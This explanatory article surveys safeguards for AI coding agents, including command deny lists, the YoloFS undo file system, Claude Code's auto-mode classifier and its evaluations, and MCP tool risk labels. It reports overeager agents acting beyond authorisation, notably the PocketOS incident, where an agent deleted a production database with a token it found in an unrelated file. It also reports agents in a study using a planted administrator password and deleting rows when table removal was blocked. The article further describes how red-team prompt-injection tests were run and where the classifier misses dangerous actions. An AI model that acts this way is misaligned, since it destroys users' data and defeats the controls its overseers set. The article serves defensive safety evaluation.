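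Some harm may never be discovered. In the study, 83% of affected users noticed the damage immediately. Another 8% remained unaware of it, in cases that security researchers reported. The true share of unaware users could be much higher, since people cannot report a leak they don't know about.

For similar reasons, the counts can't be used to rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or more who report faults on GitHub. The counts also can't be used to calculate any list's coverage, because the researchers did not record how many harmful commands the lists stopped. A company could estimate these numbers from a random sample of sessions if it recorded each command and what it did to the user's files.

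### A log of refused commands

Deny rules also stop useful work. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) counted how often this happened in his own sessions running Claude Code on fluid simulation software. Some rules barred the agent from reading files that contained unpublished or licensed methods. Other rules restricted deletions and limited the agent to one folder on a remote computer.

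Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, the harness blocked 64 commands. In 54 cases (84%), the agent had joined several commands in one line and only one part broke a rule, but the harness blocked the whole line. One typical line deleted the results of an earlier build, prepared a new build and ran it. The deletion triggered a rule, so the other two steps did not run either.

Refusing the whole line is often sensible because later steps in a chain usually depend on earlier ones. A build run without first deleting the old files, for example, may fail or give misleading results. The agent can also retry the harmless parts, so each refusal may delay the work by only a few seconds. But deleting old build files is an ordinary part of programming, and users have a reason to weaken a rule that blocks it every time.

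The log covers one person's work, and Roy points out that its counts can't be used to calculate a rate. It leaves out commands that ran normally, counts retries separately, and includes five deliberate tests of the rules. Only four refusals were classed as attempts to reach the protected files, though Roy considers this a minimum. Most of the other refusals came from limits on deletion and on where the agent could work.

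The list also took a lot of upkeep, growing from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks to protect the same two locations. The last revision added 30 rules to protect one location from 15 commands that the list already blocked for the other. Roy wanted to let the compiler (the program that turns the code into working software) read the files while keeping the agent from reading them. Even a perfect list of this kind could not have expressed that, because a rule about the text of a command cannot specify which program will use the files' contents.

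### A file system with undo

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the safeguard from the command to the files. An operating system's file system carries out every read and write, so it can observe what a command does, however someone phrased it. They built one for Linux, called YoloFS, which works like this:

1. The agent runs a command without asking. YoloFS puts any changes in a holding area and leaves the original files alone.
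2. If the command tries to open a file that needs permission, such as one in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses it and asks about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. After the command, the agent gets a summary of which files it created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to the state before the command and try something else.
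4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

YoloFS still uses a list, but it lists file locations instead of commands. A rule for a folder applies to every command and covers everything inside the folder unless the user sets a more specific rule. Whoever writes the rules needs to know where the sensitive files are, which is much easier than thinking of every command that could reach them.

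To test it, the researchers devised 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a command meant to check code for errors might delete some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the tasks and asked the user about the other one. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts did not show the damage that would follow.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of those, a setup program had replaced the project's settings, and Claude Code judged the result safe. YoloFS had kept the original files, so a user could still have rejected the changes.

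Eight out of 11 is promising, but the test was very small. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is easier to spot in a summary of three changes than in one of 3,000. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models might notice more. No human users took part, so it is unclear how many people would have caught the three cases the agent missed. A tired user could approve a long list of changes as quickly as a request to run a command.

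The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program answered every prompt by allowing the action and, where possible, choosing not to be asked again.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

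YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none. Prompts for files elsewhere fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex needed just as few prompts because it ran most commands in a sandbox, so the main advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that users and agents can see and undo changes.

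The extra protection adds little time. In a test based on real work on the Linux operating system, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 seconds at the end to save changes to more than 100,000 files.

### What undo cannot repair

If an agent sends a password to an attacker, restoring files cannot take it back, and the password file may not even have changed. This is why YoloFS prompts for permission before a command opens a sensitive file, but lets most changes go ahead and be reviewed later.

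That protection depends on the rules for each folder. In the routine tests, YoloFS let the agent work freely inside the project, where programmers sometimes keep files containing passwords. They would need to mark those files as sensitive or move them elsewhere.

YoloFS also cannot undo changes outside the file system. If an agent deletes data held by a cloud provider, as happened to the software company PocketOS, the files on the user's computer may not change. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could offer similar protections by letting users inspect and reverse changes and by requiring a check before any irreversible one. Until they do, users have to rely on each service's own backups and permissions. The best remedy for a leaked password is to replace it, but someone may already have used it by then.

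## Claude Code's auto mode: a list of actions that skip review

Some harm, such as a leaked password, can't be undone, so the actions that could cause it need a check before they happen. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves or rejects most shell commands and file edits before they run. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides instead. Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

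Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the same month, gives approval fatigue as the reason. Users approved 93% of the prompts, and the only quick way to avoid them was a setting that turned off all the checks.

Auto mode also uses a list, but of actions that skip review, so an unfamiliar command goes to the classifier. Harm can still get through in two ways: an exempt action can turn out to be harmful, or the classifier can make a mistake.

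### What goes to the classifier

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that only read or search, and actions that the user's own rules allow | None |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | None |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | Classifier |

To avoid permission prompts, many users had set rules that allowed every shell command, or every program written in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic based its list of rules to suspend on what it had seen users do, and acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

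It gives two reasons for exempting edits inside the project. Most programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, so they can review and reverse a change later. Checking every edit would also slow down routine coding.

### Effect and consent

The classifier's instructions ask what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it.

If an agent writes a script that deletes files and later runs it, the classifier, unlike a rule that matches text, can take the script's contents into account because it receives the earlier tool call that wrote the script. The classifier treats several commands joined in one line as a single action.

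Whether the user consented to an action is harder to judge. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

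Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier because the agent could use them to talk it into approving something dangerous. It also withholds the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check some facts. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic included the withheld material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

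The instructions still contain a high-risk list of more than twenty block rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. A few exceptions allow actions such as installing software that the project already declares. Unlike the command lists in the previous section, these rules describe effects in ordinary language, and the classifier has to work out whether a command would have one of those effects.

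The check has two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

### Anthropic's first tests

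Anthropic's March article reports these error rates:

| Test set | Actions | Type of error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

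The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If an agent made 250 harmless calls in a long session, the fast stage alone would block about 21 of them, enough to bring the user back in. The two stages together would block about one.

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample adds to the uncertainty because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

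In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's saved history. More block rules would do little to prevent such errors, since the classifier had already identified the danger. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

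Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this problem of consent. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of chore: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services, and deleting old files from online storage. The requests varied in how clear they were, how many items they covered, and how much damage a mistake could do. One of the vaguer requests was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

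Each simulated system contained the right items alongside similar ones that the user had no authority to touch. The researchers decided in advance which items were which, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out the requests in auto mode. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second Claude model judged whether each stayed within the user's authority, and a human who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

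| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, allowed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 93 file edits, 36.8% of all the actions, never reached the classifier. It received 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions, so the gate covered 64% of them, and even a perfect classifier could not have blocked the other 36%.

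Even without the exemption, the false-negative rate would have been high. If the classifier had checked the edits too, and missed them at the same rate as everything else, the overall rate would have fallen only from 81.0% to 70.3%. The classifier also blocked nearly a third of the authorised actions it checked. Compared with running the same agent without any checks, auto mode raised the share of requests completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, or about four more requests out of 128.

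The classifier seemed to respond to high stakes. On the more sensitive systems, its overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This looks more like a general increase in blocking than better detection of what the user had agreed to.

Ji and colleagues point out that these rates are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas most ordinary requests are easier to interpret. The study adds evidence that mistakes about consent, which Anthropic had found in a handful of cases, become very common when requests are vague. It covers one model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

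### Edits that version control may not catch

Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 happened while the agent was trying to delete files from online storage. When it couldn't find the command for this, it often edited a project file that recorded what the simulated storage contained. It used the editing tool because that was what it had, not to evade the classifier.

The 36.8% figure therefore depends a lot on how the researchers built the test. A real storage service rarely keeps its records in a file inside the user's project. In ordinary programming, edits may make up an even larger share of changes, but most are what the user asked for, and a bad one is easy to reverse.

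Anthropic's reasoning is weaker for projects whose files control live systems. Some companies describe their servers and databases in files, and software changes the real systems to match. If that happens automatically, an edit could shut down a server before anyone reviews the edit. Version control would restore the text of the file, but not necessarily the data on the server, and it can't restore work that nobody had saved to it.

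Exempting edits from review makes sense for source code that a person will read before anyone uses it. Editing a file whose contents take effect immediately is more like running a shell command.

### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Whether a classifier that misses some dangerous actions is acceptable depends on how well people would do in its place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) addresses this. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirms that the new default took effect on August 14 for individual subscribers and the Team plan.

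By then users were approving 97% of prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no. Many also bypassed the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic hired them through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The experiment recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

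| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had to approve every command, the testers would have caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation assumed a similar decline, but its reviewer started out perfect. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Unless the company randomized the timing, people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

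The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the study to explain, but the setting favoured the classifier in two ways. The testers were working on practice projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files are at risk. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and presumably nobody had asked for them. The classifier is best at recognising such commands, whereas most of the misses in March were mistakes about consent.

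People might do much better relative to the classifier on requests like those of Ji and colleagues, because a user who asks an agent to cancel "my job" knows which job that is, while the classifier has to guess. The experiment didn't test this. It also didn't compare how many harmless commands people and the classifier would have stopped, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

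### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model rated how severe any harm was on a scale where deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7 out of 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones.

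Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but it does not give the rate of harm among all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, making manual review slightly safer. Auto mode sessions might well be flagged more often, because the agent can work for longer without stopping. But longer sessions also contain more actions, so auto mode could be even safer per action than the published figures suggest.

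Users also chose their own mode. People who handle sensitive systems may prefer to approve each step, and their mistakes would do more damage. Anthropic could address both problems by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and grading a random sample of their sessions, flagged or not.

### Deliberate attacks

For the August article, Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier improved even on the withheld attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

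Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks even with permission checks turned off, with an average success rate of 0.09%. The result therefore mostly reflects the models and is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ajar* that if a model ignores an injection, it never proposes the attacker's action, so nobody learns whether the gate would have stopped it. Their method avoids this problem by putting unnecessary actions directly to the gate and recording which ones it would allow.

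Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests in its August article. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would have allowed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Willison also doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a malicious software package tells the agent to run another package that steals data.

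The exceptions to the block rules can also let harm through. When auto mode first appeared, Willison noted that it let agents install the packages a project declares, even if the project doesn't specify which version. If an attacker has tampered with the newest version, the agent may install it because the rules treat the installation as harmless. LiteLLM, a widely used package, had been compromised that same morning.

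### Damage hidden inside a program

An independent test from October 2026 shows that auto mode's performance depends heavily on what information the classifier can get. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared auto mode with several other safeguards, including one of their own called Caper. They ran the official Claude Code software but used other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so their results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well Anthropic's models perform in it.

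In one set of 682 tasks, the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request would do harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 14.8% of these tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval system. In another set of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a program that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode and 71.6% without an approval system, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance. The runs without an approval system also used simpler software than Claude Code, so neither comparison isolates the classifier's effect.

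Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the real effect of an action, but in these tasks it lacked the information to do so. The harmful program was already in the project, so its contents were not in the earlier tool calls, as they would have been if the agent had written it. In one task, the user asked for a database update, and the project's command for this also deleted three tables. Nothing in the request or the command revealed the deletion.

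Caper runs each command in an isolated environment without internet access and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. In the database task, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the model to reject the command.

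Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the set of tasks with hidden damage, so the 6.9% may make Caper look better than it is. A program could also behave well during the trial run and do harm later. But the two approaches gave the same model different evidence, and the results suggest that a classifier with better evidence could prevent much of the damage that auto mode misses.

### Auto mode by November 2026

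Auto mode has spread quickly. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, it is the default on every plan for new interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code. In October Anthropic also announced it as the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and Team subscribers.

The exemptions have narrowed somewhat. Edits inside the project still skip the classifier, but changes to protected locations, such as the folder that holds the version history, now go to it. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the user. If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code refuses the action.

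Anthropic describes dangers by their effect but still has to maintain a list of what to block, and that list has grown. The documentation describes about 45 kinds of action, some of them very specific, such as deleting temporary files by their age instead of by name. Some rules have loosened. In March, sending changes straight to a project's main branch was an example of something to block. The classifier now normally allows it, but still checks what the changes contain.

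Other changes address weaknesses that the tests exposed. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. To permit a dangerous action, a user must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't specify the branch. This requirement should reduce mistakes about consent, but it is unclear by how much, because Anthropic's August article gave no new miss rate for real overeager actions.

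Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits only while it can read the message that set them, and Claude Code may drop that message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

Blocking can itself do damage. Willison describes an outside researcher's tests in which harmful code got past auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode then stopped the agent from shutting the code down. Willison concludes that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox. In an article on containing its agents, Anthropic acknowledges that any safeguard based on probabilities will miss something, and reports that it has likewise put most of its engineering work into limiting what an agent can reach.

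For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Users can write ask rules that prompt them before those actions, even in auto mode. These rules bring back a short high-risk list. People who see only a few prompts a day may read them more carefully than the testers did, though the study did not measure that.

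## The PocketOS deletion: a destructive call with no delay

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers rely on) of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

### What happened on April 24

The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

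1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway.
3. It found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a delete request with that token. The production database disappeared, along with the backups on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

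The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the request, the token on the user's computer and the immediate deletion. The details of the staging task come from Crane's account.

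The evidence for why the deletion happened is even weaker. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An explanation that a language model writes after the event may not describe what led to the action.

The agent also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a version control program, so the rule, if quoted correctly, didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, although the same reasoning clearly applied. Crane mentions safety rules in the project's settings but doesn't say which command lists or approval prompts were active, so we can't tell whether a command list failed or there wasn't one.

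### Two ways to delete a volume

Railway's customers can manage their systems through a web dashboard or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send instructions directly. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway emailed a link for restoring it and waited 48 hours before erasing it, but it immediately erased volumes deleted through the API.

Another customer had discovered this difference eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer deleted one of them through the API, and it turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so this was probably a human mistake.

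Railway warned in its API documentation that the deletion was permanent. But a customer who knew the dashboard could reasonably have expected the API to offer the same chance to undo it.

Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. That would probably have stopped this deletion, but it would also hold up scripts that legitimately delete volumes with nobody watching. A delay lets those scripts keep running and gives people time to notice a mistake. However, a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company closed for the weekend might not notice until Monday.

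### Recovery and delayed deletion

On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. The API request had also deleted the entries for the ordinary backups, so those backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. In a later statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane accepted that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer.

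Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours too. Railway also began delaying deletion of the backups.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe a similar case from February 2026. An agent deleted a company's production database on Amazon's cloud service, along with its automatic snapshots. The company got its data back from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. In both cases, the agent couldn't reach the copy used for recovery.

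Kaya and colleagues also tested how much a built-in undo helps. They gave small AI models tasks on nine kinds of database and counted the trials in which the models lost protected records. On Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before anyone empties or removes a table, the models lost protected records in 62 of 432 trials, but the snapshots could restore them every time. On MySQL, the loss was permanent in 66 of 432 trials.

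The comparison probably overstates Cassandra's advantage. The researchers tested recovery seconds after the mistake, and they had cleared a MySQL log that might have restored some data on a real server. Across all the databases, 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss lost only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these came from a task in which the user named five tables to keep, not including the backup, and told the agent to remove everything else.

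### What the token could do

Crane complained that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes four kinds of access:

| Type | Reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which can hold many projects |
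| Project token | One environment, such as staging, in one project |
| OAuth (access for outside apps) | Whatever the user has approved |

Crane's token was an account token. A project token for staging would have protected the production database, but Crane's token was for managing domains, which a live service also needs. A project token for production could presumably still have deleted the production database, because the first three types limit where a token works but not what it can do. So Crane was wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but right that none was limited to domains.

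Railway promised to reconsider how it presents the choice of token. In August 2026 a customer, dimau, asked in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a token that would let an agent read production data without changing it. Another forum user, not the company, gave the accepted answer, which was that Railway had no such token.

Giving an agent a narrow token also does little good if it can find a broader one. In the database experiment, the researchers planted an administrator's password in a table. Agents with limited permissions saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the database had blocked. Blocking particular operations also left gaps. In a task about freeing disk space, the database blocked the commands for emptying or removing a table, so agents sometimes deleted its rows with an ordinary delete command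 (in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL).

### Why web requests are hard to list

The agent sent its request with curl, a common program for sending data over the internet. Railway's documentation also uses curl, in a harmless example that looks up the user's own name and email address. Both requests go to the same kind of web address and can carry the same token. Only the text inside them differs, and the agent's request contained the instruction "volumeDelete".

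A rule that allows curl to contact Railway therefore allows both requests, and a rule that makes the agent ask first interrupts the user for both. A more specific rule could match the word "volumeDelete", but it would miss requests inside scripts and requests to hosting companies that use other words.

Even a person who reads the whole request may not see the danger, because the request identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether it belongs to staging or production. Auto mode's classifier can have the same difficulty. Railway can look up the volume, so it is better placed to check or delay the request.

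### Risk labels on tools

Another approach replaces the general web request with separate, named tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside services in this way. A service might offer one tool for listing volumes and another for deleting them, so the client (the program that runs the agent) can treat the two differently.

Since March 2025 the authors of a tool have been able to attach four risk labels, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post on the project's blog:

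| Label | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool only read, without changing anything? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, instead of only adding to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

A tool with no labels therefore counts as potentially destructive. Clients differ in how strictly they follow this cautious default.

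The labels are only hints because the tool's developers write them and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the standard, clients should not trust labels unless they trust the server, and the blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Whether the deletion could be reversed mattered most at PocketOS, but Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that no label covers this. Even with honest labeling, a tool that deletes a volume at once and one that waits 48 hours could have identical labels.

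Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher, which labels everything, supplied 45% of the tools, and without it the unlabelled share was 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested a random sample of servers that run on the user's own computer and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Glama's directory lists an unlabelled tool, *volume_delete*, that deletes Railway volumes.

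In the larger study, only 3.1% of the tools, or about 3,000, were labeled destructive. About 25,600 had no labels. If one in eight of those were destructive, a client that asked for approval only for tools labeled destructive would miss more than half of the destructive tools. A client that followed the protocol's default and treated unlabeled tools as destructive would catch them, but users would also have to approve calls to thousands of harmless tools.

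Labels wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its request directly to the API. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the user's disk. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent that can also run curl may still find an old token in another file.

### Showing dangerous tools only when needed

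Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding risky tools until the agent needs them and has authorisation. An agent that has to summarise an email, for example, would never see the tool for sending one. Each tool has a risk level, and each risky tool also has a condition:

| Tool | Risk | Condition | Step that can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | High | Recipient confirmed | Reading the email or confirming the recipient |
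| Delete a file | High | Deletion approved | Reading the file |
| Transfer money | High | Payment confirmed | Confirming the payment |
| Update a calendar event | Medium | Event identified | Searching for events |

Before each step, the software looks for a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal and picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. λ sets how cautious the software is. At the default of 2, a high-risk tool carries a penalty of eight points, so the software will take up to seven extra steps to avoid it.

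The software then shows the agent the next tool in the chain, unless the tool is risky and its condition is unmet. In that case it shows a tool that can meet the condition, such as one that confirms a payment. If no trusted tool can do so, the risky tool stays hidden and the user has to step in.

Iyer and Babu tested this on seven models. In 240 trials per model, an email or file contained instructions to misuse a high-risk tool. Every model called the targeted tool in 25% of trials under an earlier method, which showed the model only the tools needed for the task but ignored their risk, and no model called it under the new method. When the attacker could forge the authorisation, the deterministic test agent's rate returned to 25%.

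The 25% reflects how the researchers built the test, in which 20 of the 80 tasks had a dangerous shortcut, and not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Some of the conditions are also weak. For example, reading a file can count as approval to delete it, even though someone who lets an agent read a contract hasn't agreed to have it deleted.

The method depends on somebody labelling every tool correctly. The software shows a tool if it is labelled low-risk or if all its conditions are met. If someone labels a tool high-risk but forgets to give it a condition, there is nothing to meet, so the software will show the tool whenever the chain calls for it. The software will also show a dangerous tool that someone has labelled low-risk.

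Every tool in the test had a risk level, so the results don't show what would happen to a tool without one. Iyer and Babu give borderline tools the higher level, and the natural extension is to hide an unlabelled tool until someone has assessed it. A company with twenty tools of its own could assess them all in an afternoon. On the public MCP servers in the two surveys, this rule would hide between a quarter and three fifths of the tools.

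The method also assumes that the agent can act only through the tools it sees. If one of those tools can run any command and a token is on the disk, the agent can write its own delete request. Railway's 48-hour delay would still apply to that request.
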